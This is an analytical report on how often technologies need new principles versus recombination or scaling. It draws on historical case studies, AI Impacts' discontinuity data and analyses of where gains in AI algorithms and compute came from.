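A short window is more appropriate for forecasting. Science finished 30 years ago is already available, so what matters is whether a technology still needs new discoveries. Hindsight suggests that new versions of existing weapons rarely need new discoveries but often need new components. It is much weaker evidence about transformative technologies, because most of its cases were upgrades. Isenson himself expected a study of the first atomic bomb to look different, with a few discoveries in physics accounting for most of the result.

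### Tracing medical advances

Two American medical researchers, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, feared that the government would apply Hindsight's lessons to medicine. Speaking about basic research in 1966, President Lyndon Johnson had said it was time to "zero in on the targets". Comroe and Dripps published their answer in *Science* in 1976.

*From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003) reconstructs Comroe and Dripps's method. Comroe and Dripps asked about 40 physicians to list the most important recent advances in treating the heart, blood vessels and lungs, then had 40 to 50 specialists vote on them. They identified 137 "essential bodies of knowledge" behind the top ten advances and picked 529 key articles from about 4,000. Of the 529, 41 per cent had no clinical aim when they were written, and 62 per cent were basic research.

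The second figure relies on Comroe and Dripps's broad definition of basic research, which included any work that tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, even if it concerned a particular disease. Neither figure measures how often medicine needed a new principle, because an article could be basic research and still be decades old by the time doctors used it. Open-heart surgery, one of the ten advances, combined anaesthesia, blood typing, drugs to stop clotting, ways to stop and restart the heart, and a machine to do the work of the heart and lungs. Most of these were already familiar when surgeons first used them together, and the machine was the obvious new component.

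Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies and concluded that it was not repeatable, because they had no consistent rule for deciding which knowledge was essential. For example, doctors had known for some time that giving steroids to women at risk of early labour could help the baby's lungs mature, but the treatment spread widely only after researchers pooled the results of earlier trials. If the treatment therefore depended on the statistical method for pooling trials, its history has to include a good deal of statistics, and there is no obvious point at which to stop adding earlier work.

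Grant and colleagues switched to a method based on citations. They started with recent papers on five advances in newborn care, collected the most cited 5 per cent of the sources, and repeated the process with those sources until they had four generations of papers. These went back about 17 years, and only 2 to 21 per cent of the research was basic. This shows that the share of credit given to basic research can change enormously with the method. It doesn't directly refute the 62 per cent figure, because the field, the definition of basic research and the time span all differed, and Grant and colleagues warn against reading too much into the result.

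Hindsight did better on repeatability. Two teams studied the same torpedo separately, and the longer list of events included about 90 per cent of those on the shorter one. But both teams used the same definitions and cut-off dates, so their agreement doesn't show that those choices were right.

### Five inventions on one grid

None of the four studies directly examined whether an invention recombined known parts. The cases below address that question for five well-documented inventions. Here, a "working device" means the first one that did its job, even badly, and the "last missing piece" means the final component, effect or arrangement its builders needed.

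The English engineer George Cayley set out the principle of the aeroplane in 1799, about a century before the Wright brothers began. He proposed a fixed wing for lift and a separate device for thrust. The Wrights could also draw on Otto Lilienthal's gliders, Octave Chanute's braced double wings and the petrol engine, but nobody had a reliable way to control a machine in the air. The brothers learned to bank by twisting the wings, and in October 1902 they linked the twisting to a movable rudder, which gave them control in every direction. They designed efficient propellers, their mechanic built a light engine of about 12 horsepower, and they flew in December 1903. Their control system counts as a new component because earlier builders had no reliable equivalent. The aeroplane could reasonably be called a recombination instead, since boats had long had rudders and Matthew Boulton had patented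 hinged control surfaces for aircraft in 1868.

Frank Whittle filed his patent for a turbojet in January 1930. Jet propulsion was familiar from rockets, and in 1903 the Norwegian engineer Ægidius Elling had built a gas turbine that produced more power than it used. Whittle's new step was to join a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine into an engine that pushed an aircraft with its exhaust. His first engine ran in April 1937. The delay was partly financial, because the Air Ministry showed little interest, and he let the patent lapse in 1935 rather than pay the renewal fee. Hans von Ohain independently developed a turbojet in Germany, which powered the first jet flight in 1939. The fact that two people reached the same design within a few years suggests that the parts were nearly ready. But no existing compressor was good enough, and the turbine blades needed alloys that could survive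 great heat, so the jet engine could also count as a case of new components.

The atomic bomb is the clearest case of a technology based on a new principle. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found chemical evidence of nuclear fission in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it within weeks. The first bomb exploded in July 1945. *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) estimates that the jump in explosive power equaled about 6,000 years of earlier progress. The bomb's builders already had conventional explosives, particle accelerators and an experienced chemical industry, but they had to create reactors, plutonium, large amounts of enriched uranium, and shaped explosives that could squeeze a plutonium core evenly. At its peak the project employed roughly 125,000 people. If the starting date is 1940, when fission was already known, the bomb counts instead as a case of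 new components and scaling.

The transistor came out of a failed attempt to build a different kind of amplifier. Julius Lilienfeld had applied for a patent in 1925 on using an electric field to control the current in a solid. By 1931 physicists had a quantum theory of semiconductors, and wartime radar research later gave them very pure germanium. At Bell Laboratories, William Shockley tried to build an amplifier on Lilienfeld's principle in 1945, but it didn't work. The following year John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the field. Bardeen and Walter Brattain were trying to get around this in December 1947 when they made a device that amplified by a different effect. One contact injected positive charges into the germanium, which changed the current through another contact.

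That effect makes the transistor a new principle, though less clearly than fission. Existing theory could explain the effect once it was observed, so the transistor could reasonably be called a new component instead. Isenson doubted that people who only wanted a smaller, tougher amplifier would have invented the transistor without knowing the theory of electrons in solids, but that theory was already available by 1947.

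The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) needed no new component. Biologists had known since the 1950s how the two strands of DNA pair up and that an enzyme can copy them. In 1971 researchers in Gobind Khorana's laboratory described how to copy a stretch of DNA using two primers. Kary Mullis's contribution, in 1983, was to repeat the copying many times, and he had the method working by the end of the year. Each cycle doubles the amount of DNA, so 30 cycles turn one molecule into about a billion. The heat-resistant enzyme that later made the method practical had been in the scientific literature since 1976. PCR is a clear recombination, unless one regards it as a refinement of the 1971 proposal.

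| Invention | Principle, and when people knew it | Existing components | What was new | Scaling | Last missing piece to working device | Route (fair alternative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright aeroplane | Fixed wing with separate thrust, 1799 | Gliders, braced wings, petrol engine | Control in every direction, better propellers | Little | Control, 1902, to flight, 1903: about 1 year | New component (recombination) |
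| Jet engine | Jet thrust, ancient; working gas turbine, 1903 | Compressors, turbines, burners | The arrangement, better compressors and alloys | Moderate | Arrangement, 1930, to first run, 1937: 7 years | Recombination (new component) |
| Atomic bomb | Nuclear fission, 1938 | Explosives, accelerators, chemical plants | Fission, reactors, plutonium, enriched uranium | Enormous | Fission, 1938, to test, 1945: 6½ years | New principle (new components and scaling, from 1940) |
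| Transistor | Injection of charges into a semiconductor, 1947 | Pure germanium, quantum theory of solids | The effect and the device | Little at first | Surface theory, 1946, to amplifier, 1947: under 2 years | New principle (new component) |
| Polymerase chain reaction | Copying of DNA by an enzyme, 1950s | Primers, enzymes, heating | Repeated cycles | Little | Cycling idea to first success, both 1983: under 1 year | Recombination (refinement) |

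Of the five technologies, two count as recombinations, two as new principles and one as a new component. None arrived by scaling alone. Depending on which of the alternative classifications we accept, the number of recombinations could be anywhere from zero to three.

New principles and components are far more common in these five cases than among ordinary patents. This fits the finding of Verhoeven and colleagues that novelty matters more among the most influential inventions, but it supports that finding only weakly. The five are famous partly because their histories are dramatic, and a list of railways, container shipping and mass production might have contained far more recombination.

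The intervals in the table also look more useful for forecasting than they are. All are seven years or less, but people could usually identify the last missing piece only after the device worked. In the transistor's case, the effect that mattered appeared in the same month as the amplifier. For the polymerase chain reaction, the clock could just as well start in 1976, when the heat-resistant enzyme was the last useful part to appear in the literature. The parts then sat unused for seven years, even though the invention took less than one once Mullis thought of it. (Some of that wait may have been practical, because primers were slow and costly to make until about 1980.)

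### Controlled fusion

Controlled fusion has taken far longer. In 1934 Mark Oliphant, Paul Harteck and Ernest Rutherford fused nuclei of heavy hydrogen in a Cambridge laboratory. In 1952 American scientists used a fission explosion to set off a fusion bomb. At a conference in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that somebody would find a way to control fusion within two decades.

By the mid-2020s, about 90 years after the Cambridge experiment, no fusion plant was supplying electricity to the public. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of energy from a fuel pellet after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light. This was a scientific milestone, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

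Fusion has been harder to harness than fission because of physics, not just differences in effort. A neutron can split a uranium nucleus at room temperature, and the split releases more neutrons to continue the reaction. In 1942, four years after the discovery of fission, physicists in Chicago ran a controlled chain reaction in a stack of uranium and graphite. Fusion fuel must be hotter than the centre of the Sun in most reactor designs, and it must stay hot and dense long enough to release useful energy.

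Fusion power probably doesn't depend on discovering a new principle, since fusion already works in bombs. Researchers have proposed scaling up the machines and adding new components, such as stronger magnets and materials that can withstand neutrons. Physicists also learned how hot fuel behaves in a magnetic field only as they built the machines, and it proved much harder to contain than they had hoped. A technology can therefore be far off even when its basic principle is known, so a long delay doesn't prove that a basic idea is missing.

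### Selection on success

Almost every technology in these studies worked. People write about the Wrights' aeroplane far more often than about its rivals, although the rivals used many of the same parts. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had government money and an engine about four times as powerful as the Wrights'. His aircraft crashed into the Potomac river in October 1903 and again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew. A count of successful combinations leaves out Langley's aircraft, so it overstates how reliably good parts lead to a working machine.

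Isenson recognised the problem but doubted that his teams could study failures fairly, because failure is hard to define. The Navaho missile, for instance, never entered service, but it supplied a lot of technology to other projects. An abandoned combination can leave behind useful components that would not appear in a history of the weapon alone.

Histories also leave out technologies that are still waiting for a new idea, and this subtler omission affects the estimate of how often technologies need one. The table uses a hypothetical set of 100 technologies that people wanted in 1900.

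| | Known parts were enough | Needed a new idea |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted in 1900 | 50 | 50 |
| Working by 1950 | 40 | 10 |
| Still waiting in 1950 | 10 | 40 |

In a hypothetical set of 100 technologies that people want, half need only known parts, and 50 have been built by 1950. A historian who studied those 50 would find that 80 per cent had needed only known parts, but the figure for the 50 still waiting is 20 per cent. The historian's figure is too high because the technologies that needed only known parts were built faster. If both groups had succeeded equally often, it would have been 50 per cent. General AI hasn't been built yet, so a base rate taken from successful inventions will probably overstate the chance that known parts are enough for it. The size of the correction is hard to estimate, because nobody has a complete list of the technologies still waiting or knows what each one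 lacks.

One way to reduce the bias is to start with research and follow it forwards, whether or not it succeeded. According to SSTI, an American organisation that promotes innovation, Project Retrosight did this with 29 case studies of grants for research on heart disease and stroke in Australia, Canada and Britain. Clinical research had more effect on society over 15 to 20 years, while basic research had more effect on other academics. In RAND's *New Report Helps Inform Decisions about How Science Should Be Funded* (2011), study leader Steven Wooding said that basic research was better for building knowledge over the longer term. But few grants lead to a transformative technology, so a sample of this size can't show how such technologies arise.

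A better starting point would be a list of technologies that people wanted at some past date. The chemist Robert Boyle wrote one in the 1660s that included flying, a reliable way to find longitude at sea, turning one metal into another, and the recovery of youth. Clockmakers and astronomers solved the longitude problem within about a century, and flight took until the Wright brothers. Physicists can now turn one metal into another, but only through nuclear reactions that nobody in Boyle's time could have imagined. Nobody has yet found a way to recover youth.

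## How often technologies jump ahead of their trend

Case histories favour dramatic inventions, which can make progress look more sudden than it was. Basalla (2014) observes in *Continuity and Discontinuity* that much of the public believes technology advances in leaps made by individual geniuses such as Thomas Edison and the Wright brothers. Researchers can check for such leaps by comparing the performance of each new ship, bomb or bridge with the trend before it. Performance records don't show where an invention's parts came from, so researchers also need the invention's history to judge whether sudden progress usually requires a new idea.

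### Counting a jump in years

A discontinuity is a jump in a performance measure far ahead of its earlier trend. Its size is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would normally have taken 100 years but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

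AI Impacts calls a jump "large" if it equals at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate. It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with the earlier trend, because a surprising point in sparse or erratic data may only mean that the trend was unclear. Researchers also had to judge whether each trend was linear or exponential, and when a new trend had replaced an old one.

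The number of years of progress a jump represents depends heavily on the earlier rate, as the record for superconductors shows. Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. The highest known temperature for superconduction had risen by about 0.41 kelvin a year until 1987, when a ceramic called YBa₂Cu₃O₇ raised it from 35 to 93 kelvin. At the earlier rate, that gain of 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years. Subtracting the year that had passed leaves 140, the figure in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*. The record then began to rise by 5.7 kelvin a year, a rate at which the same gain would have taken only about ten years.

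A reader of the results objected that this way of counting makes jumps hard to find in recent technologies, because they improve so fast. The objection is serious for AI, because a measure that grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate effective computing power does, would have to increase ten-billion-fold at once to jump even ten years ahead of its trend. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years in either of the AI trends it examined, chess ratings and image recognition. But the image recognition trend had only two years of earlier results, so it is weak evidence about whether AI advances smoothly.

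### The results from 2020

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated with its main results in 2020) covers 38 trends, though the number appears as both 37 and 38 in Grace's summary. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress. Twelve, or 32 per cent, had at least one jump that was both large and robust. Ten events accounted for all of the large, robust jumps.

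On average, each trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of a large, robust jump in any year, or roughly 10 per cent over a century. Such jumps still accounted for 14 per cent of total progress in the average trend, and for 38 per cent among trends that had at least one.

These figures probably overstate how common jumps are. AI Impacts collected about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly and followed up those with usable data, so it treats the 32 per cent as a loose upper bound for technology in general. The trends also overlap, with four of the ten events coming from three measures of speed across the Atlantic. However, some trends cover only short periods, so the researchers may have missed a few jumps.

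### Sorting the ten events by route

AI Impacts did not classify the events by where their parts came from, so the last column of the table is this report's judgement. Reasonable alternatives are in brackets.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years | Route (fair alternative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Scaling (new component) |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | Scaling |
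| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Scaling (recombination) |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Refinement (scaling) |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | Scaling |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Refinement (scaling) |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | 132 | Scaling (new component) |
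| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | New principle |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 | Scaling (recombination) |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | New component |

Eight of the ten events came mainly from scaling or refining a known design. Only the atomic bomb and the superconductor clearly needed a new effect or material. The bridge is a borderline case. ASCE's *George Washington Bridge* describes a span almost twice as long as any before it, built with a more flexible stiffening system that also saved nearly $10 million.

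None of the ten came about mainly through recombination, although it dominates the patent record. This is partly because many of the chosen trends measure height, length or size, and anybody with enough money can try to build a much bigger ship. Counting smaller and less robust jumps, trends in product features such as ship size averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. A new combination may also create an ability nobody had before, in which case there is no earlier trend to jump ahead of.

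Some of the jumps had little to do with better technique. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air so that the German army could bombard Paris from 75 miles away. The shells were small and the gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city, but its purpose was to frighten people. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone had a reason to build it.

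Progress after a jump also varied. Nobody built anything taller than the tallest pyramid for nearly 4,000 years, or a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about 40 years. In superconductors, by contrast, the jump began a period of much faster progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect more fast progress.

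### Steady progress that crosses a threshold

The first non-stop Atlantic flight caused a sudden jump in the record speed for crossing the ocean, even though aeroplanes had improved steadily. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Had it been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But an aeroplane needed a range of about 1,600 miles to make the crossing. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber in 1919, the record rose by sixteen years of gains in aeroplane speed in one step, and they crossed about four times as fast as the best liner.

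For the ballistic missile, the threshold itself required a high speed. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so its range depends on how fast it is moving when its engines stop. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees, the angle that carries it farthest, has a range of

R = v² ÷ g

where v is its launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its speed over the ground is v ÷ √2, which equals √(gR ÷ 2). For a range of 1,600 miles, this comes to about 6,900 knots, close to Grace's figure of 7,000. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' record of Atlantic crossings before 1957 flew at 288 knots. Rockets could have improved by tiny steps, and the first to cross the ocean would still have been hundreds of years ahead of the trend.

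People could have predicted that jump by watching rockets as well as aircraft. Grace points out that rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, so a forecaster could have estimated when rockets would reach the speed needed for an ocean crossing. A similar jump could happen in AI if a system had to be good enough at several things before anybody could use it for a job. A forecaster who tracked only whether AI could do the job would see no progress until the system met the last requirement.

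### New ideas that caused no jump

The atomic bomb jumped ahead of its trend because it used a new principle. By Grace's figures, chemical explosives had become about four times as powerful for their weight over a thousand years, or one doubling every 500 years. The first atomic bombs were about 2,250 times as powerful for their weight as the best chemical explosives, which is about 11 doublings, or 5,500 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses fuller data to reach about 7,000 years, and still gets more than 3,000 with other reasonable trend lines. It attributes the jump to the huge gap between nuclear and chemical energy rather than to the chain reaction.

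However, the bomb may not have been an advance in cost. Early bombs cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to make, in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 including a share of the development costs. TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough, since the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for every small improvement. The Atlantic liners fit this idea, since AI Impacts found much steadier progress while shipping companies were competing for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner, than in the later era of flight.

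AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* offers a likely reason why penicillin, despite its new effect, caused no such jump in American syphilis deaths. The previous treatment, arsenic combined with bismuth, reportedly cured more than 90 per cent of the patients who completed it. But it took about a year and was seriously toxic, so perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full dose. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone could finish the course. It was much easier to take, but the researchers could not measure this improvement well enough to rule out a jump in ease of treatment.

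Deaths from syphilis had also begun to fall before American factories mass-produced penicillin. The largest departure from the trend equaled five years of progress and came around 1940, when there wasn't yet enough American penicillin to treat ten people.

Superconductors show the same gap between novelty and performance. In 1986 physicists discovered a new class of superconducting ceramics, which broke the limit of about 30 kelvin that existing theory seemed to set. The first of these ceramics produced a jump of only 26 years. The 140-year jump came the next year from a related material, which could even be called a refinement of the 1986 discovery.

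The size of a jump can also depend on the measure and comparison used. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* puts the *Great Eastern* about 40 years ahead of the trend in ship length, while AI Impacts puts it 400 years ahead for weight and cargo capacity.

### A sample of 50 technologies

In 2020 the forecaster Sempere tried to estimate how common jumps are without choosing technologies because they looked abrupt. He took 50 from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. He then judged whether progress in each had ever been discontinuous, relying mainly on its Wikipedia article. His full list appears in the replies to *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, an online debate about how sudden progress in AI will be.

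| Largest plausible jump | Technologies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Big | 12 | Aviation, nuclear weapons, printing, radar, the polymerase chain reaction |
| Medium | 9 | Steam engines, glass, rail transport |
| Small | 11 | Batteries, candles, submarines |
| Probably none | 18 | Photography, telephones, roller coasters |

The 12 technologies with big jumps make up 24 per cent of the 50. Sempere assumed that a third of these jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test of being large and robust, which leaves four technologies, or 8 per cent. He rounded this to about 10 per cent. For 11 of the technologies with big jumps, he also measured the time to the first big jump, starting from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. The average was 88 years, which implies a chance of about 1 per cent a year for a technology that will have a jump at some point. Multiplying 10 per cent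 by 1 per cent gives a 0.1 per cent chance a year that any given technology will have a large, robust jump.

That matches AI Impacts' figure, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Sempere had no data of his own for the one-third discount, which is close to AI Impacts' 32 per cent. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had already studied eight technologies on the list and found jumps in three of them. Sempere took this to suggest that the discount was about right, but eight cases are too few to confirm it.

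For AI, Sempere raised the estimate to about 30 per cent, partly because GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, might itself have been a jump. He put the yearly chance at perhaps 2 per cent if AI is going to have such a jump, which implies an overall chance of about 0.6 per cent a year. He said he had not raised the estimate in a principled way, and that the probabilities might apply only while humans do the research.

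### The dispute over continuity

One critic argued that the distinction between continuous and discontinuous change is almost useless, because with enough hindsight and variables a researcher can make anything look continuous. Coronavirus cases followed a smooth curve, for instance, yet the pandemic took most people by surprise. The critic suggested asking instead whether a development was sudden for the groups it affected, such as the Aztecs when they first met large European ships.

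Sempere denied explaining jumps away. He counted radar as a big jump because it progressed so fast during the Second World War, even though engineers improved it through many versions. Radar also met the critic's own test, since it made German submarines much less effective. If he had wrongly smoothed over some jumps, the true share would be higher than 24 per cent. This answers the charge of undercounting, but his standard may be too loose. He admitted that his interest in discontinuities could lead him to see too many.

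GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, about ten times as many as the largest earlier language model. Another reader argued that OpenAI had spent more money to follow a known trend, and that a jump in spending differs from a jump in technique because forecasters can predict spending separately. This reader estimated that a secret American AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $1 trillion, or 10,000 times as much as the AI projects of the time. Even that would equal slightly less than four years of progress at the rate computing for AI was then growing.

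Sempere replied that OpenAI had still built a much larger model sooner than he expected. Results in OpenAI's paper suggested that GPT-3 was roughly on trend in how well it predicted text. A third participant pointed out that a model could be on trend by that measure and still jump ahead in something more important, such as reasoning or writing code. Distinguishing spending from technique helps trace the cause of a jump, but people affected by a sudden new ability would have to deal with it whatever the cause.

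The AI Impacts researcher also objected that some of the 50 categories were very broad. Robotics, for example, contains many technologies, so at least one is likely to have jumped even if jumps are rare in each. Sempere checked this by dividing the list into broad and narrow categories. Big jumps appeared in 5 of the 21 broad categories and 7 of the 29 narrow ones, or 24 per cent of each. Medium jumps appeared in 29 per cent of the broad categories and 10 per cent of the narrow ones. These results give the objection some support for medium jumps and none for big ones, though a sample this small could miss a real difference.

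Readers also disputed individual cases. Sempere had counted the transistor as a big jump because of the MOSFET, the type that made modern computer chips possible. But early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than existing transistors, and one reader cited data showing that the cost of computing kept falling at practically the same rate when the MOSFET appeared in 1959. Without the transistor, the share of big jumps would be 22 per cent.

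A more important objection is that the 24 per cent is the chance of a big jump at any point in a technology's history, whereas many arguments about AI concern a jump just as it reaches human level. One reader accepted the 24 per cent but put the chance of a jump at that moment well below 5 per cent, partly because so many people were already working on AI that they had probably found the easy improvements. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also starts from a low probability, and describes the arguments that general AI will be an exception as "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

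## What drove progress in AI so far

The argument over GPT-3 was partly about whether OpenAI had improved its technique or only spent more money, and the same question applies to the past decade of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three drivers of progress: compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the easiest to measure, and the amount used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. It is harder to work out how much algorithms contributed, and whether they were new ideas or recombinations. The transformer is the natural place to start because nearly all leading language models use it.

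### What the transformer joined together

The transformer began as a translation system. When Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the best translation systems relied mainly on recurrent networks. A common kind, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), dates from 1997. It reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and updates an internal memory after each. Every step depends on the one before, so a computer can't process the 50th token until it has finished the first 49.

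In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added an attention mechanism to a recurrent translation network, so it could use any word of the original sentence while generating the translation. Vaswani and colleagues later kept the attention but removed the recurrence, so a computer could process all the tokens of a training sentence at once.

Attention works as a weighted average. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query by every token's key to score how relevant each token is, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and averages the values using those weights. In symbols, the output is

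softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, d is the length of each key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. Researchers already used this formula without the division by √d. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because long keys tend to produce large scores, which they suspected of slowing down learning. With keys of 64 numbers, two scores could easily differ by 8, and softmax would then give one token 99.97 per cent of the weight. Dividing by √64, or 8, shrinks the difference to 1 and splits the weight 73 to 27.

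The table lists the main parts, with the earlier work that the 2017 paper cites for each.

| Part | What it does | Earlier work | Change in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Lets one token draw on others | Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014 | Scaled the scores and ran eight smaller attentions, or "heads", side by side |
| Self-attention | Applies attention within a single text | Cheng, Dong and Lapata, 2016; Parikh and colleagues, 2016 | Took over the work of recurrence |
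| Encoder and decoder | One half reads, the other writes | Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014 | Kept |
| Residual connections | Add a layer's input to its output, which helps in training deep networks | He and colleagues, 2016, for images | Kept |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers in a steady range | Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016 | Kept |
| Feed-forward layers | Process each token separately | None cited, but standard for decades | Kept |
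| Position signals | Mark the order of the tokens | Gehring and colleagues, 2017 | Used sine waves |
| Recurrence and convolution | Pass information along the text | LSTMs, 1997, and others | Removed |

Of the additions, using several heads clearly helped. A version with a single head scored 0.9 points lower on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. The sine waves performed almost the same as position signals that the network learned. The full system beat the best earlier English-to-German result by about 2 points, with roughly 30 per cent of the training compute.

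The transformer therefore counts as a recombination, and none of the entries in the table depends on a new principle. One could fairly call it a new component instead, because it uses multiple attention heads. Some of its novelty also came from leaving out recurrence and convolution, much as the patent counted as a new combination because it lacked coopering. Whether the transformer leaves out convolution depends on how it is described, since Vaswani and colleagues point out that its feed-forward layers are equivalent to convolutions with kernel size 1.

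### Reasoning models

Reasoning models combine language models with reinforcement learning. Both were familiar when OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in 2024. Developers had already used reinforcement learning to train AlphaGo and to make chatbots more helpful. Researchers also knew that language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. The new step was to reward long chains of reasoning on a large scale, mostly on problems whose answers a computer can check.

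*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a recent version of the process. Developers first fine-tune copies of a model on good examples in fields such as mathematics and coding. They then train these specialists further with a reinforcement learning algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization. Finally, they train a single model to imitate all the specialists.

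The algorithm has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose two attempts out of eight are right, and a right answer earns 1 point. The average is 0.25, so the right attempts score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

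This may explain why reasoning models did not arrive sooner. A model that solves a problem a quarter of the time has a 90 per cent chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, while a model that solves it once in a thousand tries has less than a 1 per cent chance. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) mentions several studies in which this kind of training worked much less well on small models. Both parts of the combination existed, but one had to become good enough first, which it did largely through scaling.

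By this account, reasoning models are a recombination of known techniques. Their progress could also fairly be attributed to scaling, because much of their advantage comes from using more compute on each answer.

### Gains that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues (2024) used data on hundreds of language models to estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which algorithms were responsible.

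One study began with ablations, experiments that undo one improvement at a time. If a small model needs 20 units of compute to reach a certain accuracy with an improvement and 30 without it, the improvement makes training 1.5 times as efficient. Most of the gains were modest. A newer activation function, which shapes each artificial neuron's output, made training 1.17 times as efficient, a newer way of marking position 1.44 times, and moving the normalisation step 1.87 times.

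Together, the improvements helped even less than their separate gains suggest. Multiplying those gains, including the change from an LSTM to a transformer, gives a total of 21.7 times, but the measured total was only 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than a real Model T because the other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Adding other studies' estimates for improvements they could not test raised the total to about 76 times, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

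They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes to see whether the gap between the two changed with scale. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. About 1.9 units of loss come from the unpredictability of the text itself, so no model can remove them. The table shows the curves they fitted to the remaining loss, where C is the number of calculations used in training.

| | LSTM | Transformer |
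|---|---|---|
| Removable loss | 39.7 × C^(−0.067) | 86.2 × C^(−0.093) |
| Extra compute needed to halve it | About 31,000 times | About 1,700 times |

The second row follows from the exponents, since 2^(1 ÷ 0.067) is about 31,000 and 2^(1 ÷ 0.093) is about 1,700. The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 18-fold each time developers halve the removable loss. According to the fitted curves, a transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM when the removable loss was 3.4, and 29 times as efficient when it was 2.5. At 2017 budgets, the advantage would have been about 77-fold.

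The size of a gain like this depends on scale, which was not true of most later improvements. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the main changes made to transformers since 2017, the scaling exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089, so those changes gave about the same benefit at every scale they tested.

The other scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake that wasted little compute in small models but a good deal in large ones. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on larger models. With 100 times the compute, this meant a model about 29 times larger, trained on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally, which would be roughly tenfold each for the same increase in compute.

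These changes account for a 3,360-fold total gain when extrapolated to 2023 budgets. Because the factors multiply, the table gives each one's share of the logarithm of that total.

| Change | Gain | Share of log gain | Route (fair alternative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% | Recombination (new component) |
| Balancing model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% | Refinement |
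| All other changes included | 2.6 times | 12% | Mostly refinement |

Gundlach and colleagues reported a total gain of 6,930 times in their abstract for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, but the newest version of the paper gives roughly half that. In both versions, scale-dependent changes account for nearly nine-tenths of the gain on a log scale. The new total leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which could come from better data, many small improvements or errors in the extrapolation.

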